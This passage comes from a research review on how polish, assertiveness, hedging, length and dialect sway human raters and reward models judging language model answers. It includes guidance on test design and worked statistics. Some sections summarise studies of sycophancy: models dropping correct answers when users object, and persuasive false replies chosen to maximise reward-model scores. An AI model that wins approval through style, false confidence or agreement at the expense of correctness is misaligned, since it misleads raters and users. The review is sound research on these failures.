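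The share due to style also depended on the kind of rewrite, falling from 26% to under 19% when the researchers used a generic request to rewrite the essay. Nobody graded the rewritten essays, so the findings are about predicted scores. A rater test avoids this last problem because people judge every version.

A style shift is uniform if polishing helps wrong answers as much as correct ones. Testers can check this by comparing how often the polished version wins when both answers are correct and when both are wrong. If it wins 65% of the time when both are correct and 75% when both are wrong, either the model polished the wrong answers more heavily or raters rely on polish more when the content is poor. Adding the errors by hand largely rules out the first explanation.

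### Checking that facts and hedges survived

Kunievsky and Pertusi had GPT-4o compare each rewrite with the original and judge whether the content was the same, ignoring style. It rejected between 0.2% and 4% of the rewrites, depending on the level. These low rates don't guarantee that the rewrites kept the original's hedges, because a checker that ignores style may ignore hedges too. In the paper's example, a student wrote that "some might argue" for projects designed by teachers. This became "some argue" in the generic rewrite and "some people think" in two of the low-level ones. The change hardly matters in a school essay, but in a test of raters it would make the effect of polish hard to separate from the effect of assertiveness.

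Models often change how certain a claim sounds when they paraphrase it. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase scientific findings one sentence at a time. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases changed how certain the finding sounded. Across the study's scientific and medical tasks, most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Instructions to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the same certainty reduced the average rate for paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%. The remaining changes raised certainty about as often as they lowered it, so they could cancel out in an average and still spoil individual pairs.

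Rewriting an answer twice may distort its certainty more than rewriting it once. When Belem and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrase sentences from radiology reports, it had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. The versions to check are therefore the two that raters will see, not the first draft.

Asking for a light edit doesn't reliably prevent changes in meaning either. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave models student essays with an expert's feedback and, in one condition, asked them to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready". A Claude Haiku model reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and removed the "perhaps" from the claim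 about America.

People should therefore check every item. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test can list the factual claims in each version, and the two lists should match. To check certainty, Belem and colleagues showed annotators two unlabeled versions and asked which sounded more certain, with "no clear difference" as an option. The 129 annotators agreed only weakly (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so each pair needs several checkers.

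Another way is to mark each claim as hedged, qualified or assertive, as two coders did in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of overconfidence in language models. They agreed poorly at first, with a kappa of 0.498, then reread the definitions, scored everything again and agreed perfectly. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems because they had already scored the same texts. It would be better to practise on spare items until coders apply the definitions consistently, and then code the real items once.

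If any version fails a check, it is safest to drop the whole question, as Liu and colleagues did. Otherwise some kinds of pair may end up with easier questions than others.

### Measuring how much polish there is

Knowing that polished answers win 65% of the time is of limited use without knowing how heavily they were polished. A related method measures degrees of style. Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, wanted to measure how boldly researchers promote their work, separately from how good the work is. They extracted the methods and results from 8,485 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. A language model then wrote 30 new abstracts for each paper, each in the voice of a different persona, such as an overly cautious statistician. They kept each abstract within 15 words of the original's length so that length would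 not distort the comparison.

The researchers built the scale by having GPT-4o compare personas' abstracts for the same paper and choose the one that made the stronger claims. To give each persona a score for rhetorical strength, they used 8,700 of these comparisons to fit a Bradley–Terry model, the formula that links reward scores to preference labels. They then compared every paper's real abstract with its 30 artificial ones to place it on the same scale. An abstract that won all 30 comparisons would have had an infinite score, so they added a statistical penalty that pulls extreme scores towards the middle.

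The method assumes that the personas cover the full range of real abstracts and that the judge can recognise stronger claims. Both assumptions seem reasonable here. The most cautious persona beat 14% of the real abstracts and the boldest beat 94%. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human judges in 88.4% of the 69 comparisons that people also judged.

Bolder abstracts did not get better reviews (the correlation was −0.015), but each extra point of rhetorical strength was associated with about 24 more citations, even among papers with similar review scores from the same field and year. The reviewers had the whole paper, so they may have had better evidence than the abstract. The link with citations could have other causes, since famous research groups may write more boldly and also attract more citations.

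A rater test could use the same approach to compare several levels of polish, but the judge would need a different question. Qiu and colleagues asked which abstract was more "over-hyped". Their method keeps the results constant but lets the claims vary, and making a stronger claim from the same results changes the content. The judge should instead say which answer looks more polished.

### Showing the pairs to raters

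Each rater should see each question only once. Someone who has compared the two plain versions may remember the answer when the crossed pair comes up, and will probably notice that the test is about style. With 60 questions and 60 raters, for example, researchers can divide both into six groups and rotate the six kinds of pair so that each group of raters sees each group of questions in a different kind of pair. Every rater then judges all 60 questions, ten in each kind of pair, so each kind receives 600 votes.

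The program that displays the answers should randomize their order to avoid the kind of order effect that may have influenced Soukup's results. Ordinary pairs from the real project can serve as filler, like the extra voices in the Montreal experiment.

Everything else should match the real project, especially the question raters answer, but also the instructions, the time allowed and access to web search. The researchers should give no feedback until the test is over, because Warren and colleagues found that the effects of their confidence and source indicators disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct.

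### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose raters choose the correct answer over the wrong one 80% of the time when both are plain, and the polished answer over the plain one 65% of the time when both are correct. How often will they choose the correct answer in the crossed pair?

The Bradley–Terry formula gives a prediction if each percentage is first converted into a weight, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. A rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so correctness has a weight of ln 4 = 1.39. A rate of 65% means odds of 65 to 35, so polish has a weight of ln(65/35) = 0.62. In the crossed pair the two weights work against each other:

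P(plain correct beats polished wrong) = sigmoid(1.39 − 0.62) = sigmoid(0.77) = 68%

So polish raises the share of false labels from 20% to 32%, even though these raters care far more about correctness than about polish.

Now suppose the questions are harder and raters pick the correct answer only 55% of the time. The weight of correctness falls to ln(55/45) = 0.20, while the weight of polish stays at 0.62. Raters are then predicted to choose a correct, plain answer over a wrong, polished one sigmoid(0.20 − 0.62) = 40% of the time, so most labels favour the wrong answer. The table gives the prediction for every kind of pair.

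| Expected winner | Opponent | Raters spot 80% of errors | Raters spot 55% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain correct | Plain wrong | 80% | 55% |
| Polished correct | Polished wrong | 80% | 55% |
| Polished correct | Plain correct | 65% | 65% |
| Polished wrong | Plain wrong | 65% | 65% |
| Polished correct | Plain wrong | 88% | 69% |
| Plain correct | Polished wrong | 68% | 40% |

There is a simple rule for when this reversal happens. Let c be how often raters choose the correct answer when both are plain, and p how often they choose the polished answer when both are correct. The plain correct answer loses most crossed pairs when its weight is the smaller one:

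ln(c / (1 − c)) < ln(p / (1 − p))

Both sides of the inequality use the same increasing function, so it holds exactly when c < p. Polish outweighs correctness when raters' accuracy on plain pairs is below polish's own win rate. That rate is 65% here, so raters who are right on 60% of plain pairs, which is better than chance, would still produce more false labels than true ones on crossed pairs.

### Why the crossed pair needs its own measurement

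The formula assumes that correctness and polish have separate effects that add up, but real raters may use polish mostly to break ties. Suppose raters know the answer to 60% of the questions and always choose correctly on those, whatever the style. On the other 40% they guess, and polish sways them. They would still score 80% on plain pairs (60% plus half of 40%), and polish could still win 65% of the time when both answers are correct. But in the crossed pair they would choose the correct answer 74% of the time (60% plus 35% of 40%), not the 68% that the formula predicts.

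The true figure could also be lower than the prediction. Headings and bold type might distract raters from an error they would have noticed in a plain sentence, or make them less inclined to check. The only way to find out is to show raters the crossed pair and count their choices.

About 550 independent comparisons are enough to measure a rate near 65% to within 4 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), and with p = 0.65 and n = 550 this comes to 0.04. Halving the margin would take four times as many comparisons.

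Testing the formula's prediction takes more data, because the prediction is uncertain too. With 550 comparisons for each of the three rates, the difference between the predicted and measured figures has a margin of error of about 7 points, which is too wide to distinguish reliably between 68% and 74%. But usually only the measured rate matters, since it shows how many labels are false.

Votes from the same rater are not independent, because some people like headings much more than others. If two votes by one rater have a correlation of 0.1, ten votes from that person carry about as much information as 5.3 votes from different people. The 600 votes in the design above would be worth about 316 independent votes, with a margin of error of about 5 points, and repeated questions would widen that margin further. The analysis should allow for both kinds of repetition, for example by repeatedly resampling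 whole raters and whole questions to see how much the result changes.

### How the test can go wrong

If the polished rewrites added facts, the test will overstate how much raters prefer polish. The sign of this is a polish effect concentrated in pairs where the polished version is longer or makes more claims. Having raters explain each choice in a sentence, as the HelpSteer3 raters did, also helps. If they often write that the polished answer "explains why", they may be describing real content. Repeating the analysis with only the pairs whose claims match exactly will show how much of the effect remains.

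If polishing removes hedges, raters may prefer the polished answer because it sounds more certain. Researchers can check for this by separating the items whose original draft contained a hedge from those whose draft did not. If the polished version wins 75% of the time in the first group and only 55% in the second, raters were probably responding to the extra certainty, so the difference is evidence about assertiveness rather than polish.

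Accuracy on the plain pairs can also reveal a bad set of questions. If raters are almost always right, the errors are too obvious for the test to show how polish affects difficult judgments. If they score clearly below chance, either the answer key is wrong or the false answers are more believable than the true ones.

The hardest problem to correct is that some raters guess the purpose of the test. Some will then resist polish to look fair, and others may favour it because they think the researchers want them to. One sign of this is a polish effect that shrinks, grows or reverses during the session, though tiredness could also cause that. Raters can also be asked afterwards what the test was about, and a different polish effect among those who name style is another sign. Removing the raters who guessed correctly could bias the result, since they may be the ones who notice style most. It is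 better to report the results with and without them, and to look separately at each rater's first few votes, cast before they had much chance to guess the purpose.

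## Whether confidence and polish hide errors from raters

Researchers can only call a rater's vote a mistake if they know which answer was right. Most of the experiments that meet this condition date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now obsolete, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Their error rates for models are therefore out of date, but their findings about human readers should stay relevant for longer.

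### Wrong answers in good English

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, came close to testing a plain correct answer against a polished wrong one. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways. Some answers contained factual errors, some imitated a learner's English, and each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. The researchers edited answers that lacked the intended faults. Then 377 American crowdworkers with strong track records made 5,280 comparisons, pairing every kind of answer with every other in both orders. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji call this second group experts, though the task required no subject expertise.

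The researchers converted the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Elo uses the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, where a 100-point lead gives a 64% chance of winning. A tie counts as half a win.

| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, fluent, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, grammatical errors, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
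| Correct, fluent, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, fluent, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |

The major errors were obvious. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", an invented mixture of flute-playing and yoga. The crowdworkers still rated answers with major errors above short correct ones, and about the same as correct ones in faulty English. The experts ranked them last of the four types of answer.

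The ratings imply that crowdworkers would choose a correct answer over a badly wrong one 59% of the time when both are fluent, and a fluent answer over an ungrammatical one 61% of the time when both are correct. By the crossover rule, fluency slightly outweighed correctness for these raters. The experts' figures are 83% and 58%, so correctness easily outweighed fluency for them.

These percentages come from ratings fitted to all the votes, not from direct counts of crossed pairs. The crowdworkers' ratings also lie close together, and their votes agreed with the experts' barely more than chance (kappa 0.08), so many crowdworkers probably read carelessly. Careless reading would explain the result, but the result would still be a problem, because a hurried reader notices bad grammar sooner than a false claim. The short answers are a less clean test because a 50-word answer also leaves things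 out.

### Errors in assertive answers

Current models seldom write ungrammatical English, so tone now matters more in ratings. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied tone with instructions that raters could not see. Five models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One instruction asked for an authoritative, assertive and persuasive answer, and another for a cautious and uncertain one, as if the model did not know the topic. A third asked for long words and technical terms, and a fourth for simple language suitable for a child. The models also answered with no style instruction.

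This produced 1,500 outputs, and crowdworkers made 7,200 annotations on them, including quality checks. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. Telling a model to sound confident might also change how many errors it makes, so the authors checked 300 of the examples themselves. The table shows the share of answers that the crowdworkers and the authors each marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

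| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported fewer errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, while the authors found more errors in the assertive answers. Crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the authors' rate in cautious answers, but at about an eleventh of the authors' rate in assertive ones. They were also much less likely than the authors to notice when an assertive answer misrepresented information in the user's request, marking this in 2.6% of assertive answers, compared with the authors' 19.3%.

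The authors' percentages match 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones. Those counts are too small to establish that assertive answers contain more errors. The gap between crowdworkers and authors grew from 5 points to 22, somewhat more than chance would readily produce.

However, answers written with no instruction already had a gap of 16 points, and the assertive instruction added only about six, which could easily be chance. Most of the contrast comes from the cautious answers, so it seems likelier that hedging makes readers more careful than that assertiveness makes them less careful. The cautious answers also differed in content, tending to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the answers that remained for this comparison were a selected group.

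Complex language didn't have the same effect. Crowdworkers marked factual errors at about the same rate in simple and complex answers. The authors found errors in about 11 of 59 complex answers and 15 of 60 simple ones, which is again a small difference in absolute terms. Technical vocabulary might have been a reasonable sign of accuracy in these answers, but the crowdworkers' error marks don't suggest that they treated it as one.

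Quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with rated assertiveness and 0.53 with rated complexity. Hosking and colleagues point out that the cause could run in either direction, since raters may perceive a good answer as more assertive. The rating form makes this more likely because it asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, so a well-argued answer could score highly without being especially bold.

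The crowdworkers were instructed to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. They received £0.60 for marking errors in a pair of answers. At the reported median of just over £13 an hour, the typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. The low rates in the table may reflect the time available as much as tone.

### How a bad impression spreads

Hosking and colleagues found a halo effect in a separate experiment with 900 outputs. As an attention check, they sometimes showed raters an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored the mismatched answer below the competing answer more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention.

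But the raters also marked the mismatched answers more often for factual errors and self-contradiction, and neither fault depends on the prompt. A correct recipe for sloe gin is still correct and consistent if the user asked how to mend a bicycle. The raters seem to have decided that the answers were bad and then found faults to match.

Part of the effect on factual errors may have arisen because some raters compared news summaries with the article in the prompt, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. A summary of a different article would contain many claims that the prompt's article doesn't support. This wouldn't explain the extra marks for self-contradiction so easily.

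The check shows that raters may not judge factual accuracy separately even when they have a separate box for it. It involves irrelevance rather than style, so it doesn't show that a good impression from polish carries over to accuracy ratings in the same way.

The same experiment compared each kind of error with the overall quality scores, which came from different raters. Refusing a reasonable request lowered quality scores most, and factual errors lowered them much less. This probably understates how much raters care about accuracy, because the analysis relied on errors marked by crowdworkers, and the later comparison with the authors suggests that crowdworkers miss most factual errors.

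### The penalty for hedging

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared hedges and expressions of certainty separately with a plain statement. They recruited 25 Americans for a quiz about obscure capital cities, with help from an AI agent called Marvin. For each of 106 questions, players saw only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

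Players relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time after either an expression of certainty or a plain opening such as "It's", and about 10% of the time after a hedge. Expressing certainty barely increased reliance because players already took an unqualified statement as confident.

In further versions of the game, new groups of 25 players saw full answers, learned after each round whether they had chosen well, and lost a point for relying on a wrong answer. For one group, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Players relied on such answers 73% of the time. Marvin's tone matched its accuracy in the remaining 30 rounds, but these players made the right choice only 86% of the time. Another group, whose Marvin had started by hedging on correct answers, made the right choice 98% of the time in those last 30 rounds.

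Votes in existing preference data show a weaker version of the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues searched four datasets for hedges and expressions of certainty. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose plain answers 9% more often than emphatic ones and chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones.

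This analysis had no answer key, so the hedged answers may have lost because they were worse. The preference against hedging is also small and affects few labels, since about 95% of answers contained no hedge. Yet a reward model trained on the datasets gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The researchers scored incomplete replies that stopped before naming a city, so these numbers don't measure how the model would score finished answers.

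A test of whether assertiveness sways raters should include a plain version of each answer as well as a hedged and an emphatic one. With only the two extremes, a tester could mistake raters' dislike of hedging for a preference for bold claims. These preferences need different remedies, because a hedge may contain information the user needs.

### Longer explanations of the same answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied confidence and length independently. In the second of two experiments, 179 of the 301 American participants each read 40 answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each was right. The models wrote every explanation at three levels of confidence and three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest version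 gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

Different people saw different versions of the same answer, so the quality of the answers could not explain differences in trust between versions. People trusted answers more when the wording was more confident. They also trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted answers with no explanation least.

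Long explanations made people more confident but did not help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured how well people told them apart by calculating how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant.

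The probabilities that the models internally assigned to their answers contained the information that readers lacked. On the same measure, these probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The ordinary explanations in the first experiment conveyed little of this information, and readers scored about 0.6.

The readers mostly lacked the knowledge to do better than the model on their own. When they overruled a model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. A specialist might well have found faults in the long explanations. The experiment also measured trust in one answer at a time, not how often raters would choose a long wrong answer over a short correct one.

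### Persuasive falsehoods

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between true and false answers. They collected 266 misconceptions and, for each one, had a model write two replies to a user who believed it. One reply corrected the user and explained why, while the other argued persuasively that the user was right. Five crowdworkers compared each pair without looking anything up, which gave 1,330 votes.

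Although the paper is about sycophancy, this experiment mainly tests persuasion. The crowdworkers were not the user and did not necessarily share the user's belief, so if they preferred a false reply, it had to be for its argument and writing rather than its flattery.

People usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder. Difficulty was measured by the probability Claude 2 assigned to the false claim. The easiest group included the claim that sound can travel through a vacuum, and the hardest included the claim that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational.

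The researchers generated 4,096 versions of each false reply and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, so the result is closer to a stress test than to an estimate for ordinary preference data. It does resemble late training, when a model has had many chances to learn what gets rewarded. The researchers also acknowledge that the answer key may contain mistakes. The hardest group includes the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, which is at least arguable, and any such item would make raters look worse than they are.

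The reward model used to train Claude 2 also judged the replies. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the false reply to the explained correction 45% of the time. When the correction was only a short remark such as "I don't think that's right", it preferred the false reply for 95% of the misconceptions. This second comparison is close to a test of a polished false answer against a plain correct one, except that the plain answer gave no reasons. Human raters did not judge that pairing.

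### When raters can check

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave 12 programmers, mostly students, pairs of answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a programming help site. One answer came from ChatGPT and the other was the answer the asker had accepted. Both had the same fonts and code formatting. Participants could search the web and run code to check the answers, but they could not look for the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They had 20 minutes and assessed about five pairs each, 56 in total.

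Raters failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time, even with tools available to them. But they preferred the human answer to ChatGPT's in 65% of pairs, despite ChatGPT's fluent style, and rated human answers higher for correctness (4.41 versus 3.21 on a five-point scale).

Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77% were wrong. But ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so about 63% of its preferred answers would have been wrong if participants had chosen without regard to accuracy. The sample is too small to read much into the difference.

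When asked why they had missed errors, seven of the 12 participants mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable answers. These accounts are useful clues, but people don't always know what influenced them. The two answers also differed in far more than style, so the study can't separate the effect of articulate prose from that of extra detail. Participants could usually tell which answer was ChatGPT's, and their opinion of ChatGPT may also have affected their choices.

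### Tests since 2025

Research on how people judge models' answers has lagged behind the models. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues reviewed research on sycophancy in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) and found that it doesn't evaluate how people perceive the answers. Newer work often measures only the models.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped a correct answer when a user objected, but every model with later training did drop correct answers. This fits the idea that raters reward agreement. But later training also includes imitating example answers, so the pattern doesn't show that preference labels are responsible.

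Studies that include human raters sometimes use them to check an AI judge. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), 19 undergraduates who had passed a maths and reading test each judged 16 answers to competition-level maths problems, half with the model's justification and half without. The aim was to find out which AI raters behave most like people. The same design could also test whether justifications help people spot errors, but it would need many more than the 304 judgements collected here.

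*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) is a qualitative study in which evaluators scored model answers over three rounds. They tended to treat dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible or relevant, and they missed factual errors in those answers. The study did not vary the number of references while holding the text fixed, so the effect of references can't be separated from the effect of density.

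In Warren and colleagues' experiment, signs of confidence and sources lost their effect once people knew whether an answer was correct, which suggests that people use such signs as a substitute for knowing. Raters of preference data are seldom told whether an answer is correct.

Better models could make the problem larger or smaller. Wrong answers are rarer now, so raters have fewer chances to choose one. But the remaining errors are probably harder to spot, and style influences raters most when they can't see the difference in content. These studies don't show which effect is larger. They also don't isolate the effect of headings and bold type, for which votes on public comparison sites provide more evidence.

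### Whether style is an honest sign of quality

Style may be a sensible guide for a rater who can't check an answer. People who know a subject usually write about it fluently and in detail, and a stronger model tends to get more facts right and write better prose. On this view, a rater who prefers the confident, well-written answer is making a good guess from limited evidence rather than showing bias.

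When Zhou and colleagues had nine models answer exam questions, answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers and 25% for guessing. It was therefore reasonable to trust the confident answers more, but not to rely on them 90% of the time. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 existing votes and found that raters favoured truthful answers when other features were equal. However, that analysis used GPT-4 to judge which answers were more truthful, and those judgements may also be biased by style.

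Experiments that assign style at random show that style affects judgements even when it carries no information, but they can't rule out that relying on style serves readers well elsewhere. In the work of Steyvers and colleagues, long explanations were no more likely than short ones to accompany correct answers, but readers had no way of knowing that. Wu and Aji likewise paired fluent English with false claims more often than the two occur together in ordinary life.

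Studies of naturally occurring answers have the opposite weakness, because they don't separate style from content. The programmers in the study by Kabir and colleagues might have preferred the articulate answers for their content. Content might also explain the link between hedges and rejection in the preference datasets that Zhou and colleagues searched, and the 0.68 correlation between assertiveness and quality.

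Hosking and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing whether style is an honest sign of accuracy. They used hidden instructions to vary the style of a model's answers, then measured how often each style was wrong and how raters responded to it. In a small sample, assertive answers contained more errors than cautious ones, which is evidence against treating assertiveness as a sign of accuracy. Answers in complex language contained fewer errors, so the case for treating that style as a sign of accuracy is stronger. But the experiment isn't decisive either, because a model that sounds sure when instructed to may differ from one that sounds sure without the instruction.

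People use confidence well when it is reliable. In the version of Zhou and colleagues' quiz where Marvin's tone always matched its accuracy, players made the right choice 97% of the time. This result favours models that hedge when they are likely to be wrong, and counts against telling raters to ignore tone altogether.

Even when polish is a real sign of correctness, relying on it can produce bad labels. Suppose that exactly one of two answers is right, and that the more polished one is right in 60% of such pairs. A rater who can't check the answers does best by always choosing the more polished one, and will be right 60% of the time. But the more polished answer then gets 100% of the preference labels, so a reward model trained on them will learn a much stronger link between polish and quality than exists. The rater has added no knowledge of the content, and a program that measured polish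 could have produced the same labels.

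## Whether raters and reward models favour standard and formal language

The experiments on confidence and polish mostly compared answers in standard English. It is harder to tell whether people also prefer standard English to a dialect, or formal words to plain ones, because the research measures three different things: how people rate answers in a dialect or casual style, how reward models score such answers, and what models associate with people who write that way. A finding about one doesn't necessarily apply to the others. A model could associate African American English (AAE) with badly paid jobs and still score an answer in AAE fairly, and a reward model could give lower scores to answers in a dialect that its raters never saw.

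### How people rate answers in dialect and slang

People who speak a dialect don't necessarily want a model to use it. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 Black Americans who use AAE and 487 LGBTQ+ Americans who use Queer slang. Each participant watched two short videos and was asked ten difficult questions about each, such as what colour watch a woman was wearing. An AI agent offered help in standard English for one video and in the participant's own variety for the other. As in Zhou and colleagues' capital-cities quiz, participants saw only the opening of each reply, such as "Hello there, I think it's", and decided whether to rely on the agent.

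The main analysis left out people who did not recognise which variety the agent was using. The remaining 399 AAE speakers relied on the standard agent 72% of the time and on the AAE agent 68%. They also trusted the standard agent slightly more and found it less frustrating, and 70% said they preferred it. The Queer slang speakers' preferences split almost evenly between the two agents, and the small difference in their reliance (71% against 69%) could be chance.

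Among AAE speakers, the gap was much larger in their answers to the direct question than in their actual decisions. This matters for preference data because a preference label is an answer to the direct question.

Many AAE speakers who chose the standard agent called it easier to understand or more professional, and one wrote that the AAE agent sounded as if it didn't "know how to speak proper English". Others had nothing against AAE but disliked hearing it from a machine, especially one that someone who wasn't Black might have programmed. That objection can't arise in studies of human speakers, where the speaker really uses the variety. A preference label would be the same for both reasons, although the first is close to the prejudice that guise studies found and the second is a fair opinion about how a product should behave.

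The wording of the replies may also have affected the result. GPT-4 translated the standard phrases into AAE, and the researchers kept the translations that at least four of five checkers recognised as AAE. The checkers assessed the dialect but not how certain each phrase sounded, and models often change certainty when they paraphrase. Some participants said they preferred the standard agent because it sounded sure.

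People's preferences also depend on the setting. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans which variety of English a model should use in seven situations. The table shows how many people chose each option.

| Setting | Always standard English | AAE always, on request, or to match the user | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing emails | 72 | 29 | 3 |
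| Customer service chatbot | 43 | 50 | 11 |
| Teaching avatar | 40 | 56 | 8 |
| Professional assistant | 35 | 60 | 9 |
| Personal assistant | 30 | 69 | 5 |
| Household assistant | 27 | 67 | 10 |
| Completing text messages | 22 | 75 | 7 |

Few people wanted AAE all the time, and the highest figure was 20, for the household assistant. Most of those in the middle column wanted to choose for themselves or have the model adapt to them. If a rating task doesn't say where an answer will appear, raters have to imagine a setting, and this survey suggests their choice of variety will depend on the setting they imagine.

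Sandoval and colleagues also had 228 Black Americans judge continuations of interview transcripts and social media posts, some by people and others by three language models. They rated statements about each passage from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). For the AAE interviews, they saw more features of AAE in GPT-4o mini's continuations (1.18) than in the real speakers' words (0.18). On average they didn't find the models' AAE offensive, but they leaned slightly towards calling Llama 3's posts mocking (0.14, against −0.79 for posts by people).

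If a model writes the African American English (AAE) half of a matched pair, it may use a heavier dialect than people do, and raters may be reacting to the exaggeration. The annotators weren't asked which passage was better, so their ratings don't measure preference.

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) had native speakers of ten varieties of English rate GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replies to messages in their own variety. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to match the writer's style, raters found its replies 9% more stereotyping and 6% worse at understanding the message. Speakers of standard American and British English reported similar changes, so the instruction seems to have made the replies worse in ways that had little to do with dialect. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that people dislike dialect in answers. Raters found GPT-4's imitations warmer than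 GPT-3.5's and better at understanding the message, but also 18% more stereotyping.

Raters also found GPT-3.5's ordinary replies to the eight less prestigious varieties 25% more demeaning than its replies to standard English. Those replies contained at most 16% as many features of the writer's dialect as the messages did. The result is therefore about how the model treated people who wrote in a dialect, and it can't show how raters react to dialect in an answer.

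Formal language gets mixed reactions even when everyone accepts it as correct. Some speakers of standard English in the same experiment called the replies "very formal" or "somewhat stilted". In the study by Basoah and colleagues, Queer slang speakers praised the standard agent's formality in 60 comments and called it bland in 28. They felt more connected socially to the slang agent but also found it more frustrating. The guise studies found a similar split between sounding competent and sounding likeable.

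### Preferences for particular words

Raters could also favour individual words typical of a register. Language models became known for overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate", and one explanation is that raters liked them. Juzek and Ward (2025) tested this explanation in two steps in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*.

Researchers first looked for words that a model uses more often after instruction and preference training. They gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 the first half of each of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had both write the rest. One version had only learned to predict text, while the other had also had the instruction and preference training. The second version used "underscore" as a verb 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the first, and "nuanced" 51 times, compared with fewer than one. Because the two versions differ in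 more than preference training, these counts alone don't show that raters were responsible.

The second step was an experiment with people. The trained Llama model wrote up to 500 short abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords. The researchers removed any abstract that contained one of 21 notorious words such as "delve". They scored the rest by how many of the newly common words each used, and paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest-scoring one of similar length. They kept 30 pairs and recruited 400 people, mostly from African countries, because companies often hire raters in poorer countries. They excluded nearly half of the participants for failing the attention or speed checks or finishing too few items, which left 4,039 choices.

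In Juzek and Ward's study, people chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. This is significant in a simple test that treats every choice as independent, but the choices may not be independent, since each person made up to 20 and each pair of abstracts received about 135. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its reported z-score of 33.2 tests whether the rate differs from zero, when an even split would be 50%. That score implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points (0.524 / 33.2), so the result is about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which is too close to rule out chance.

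The pairs weren't fully matched either. The model wrote the two abstracts separately, though from the same keywords, so one may have made more sense than the other. The experiment is best read as weak evidence for a small preference.

The words may not all affect people's choices in the same way. People chose the wordier abstract 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% of the time in the other pairs. The researchers noticed this only afterwards and suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out. If so, a word that once made readers prefer an answer could start to put them off as they come to associate it with AI, and old preference labels would then be a poor guide to what readers prefer now.

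### Register and correctness

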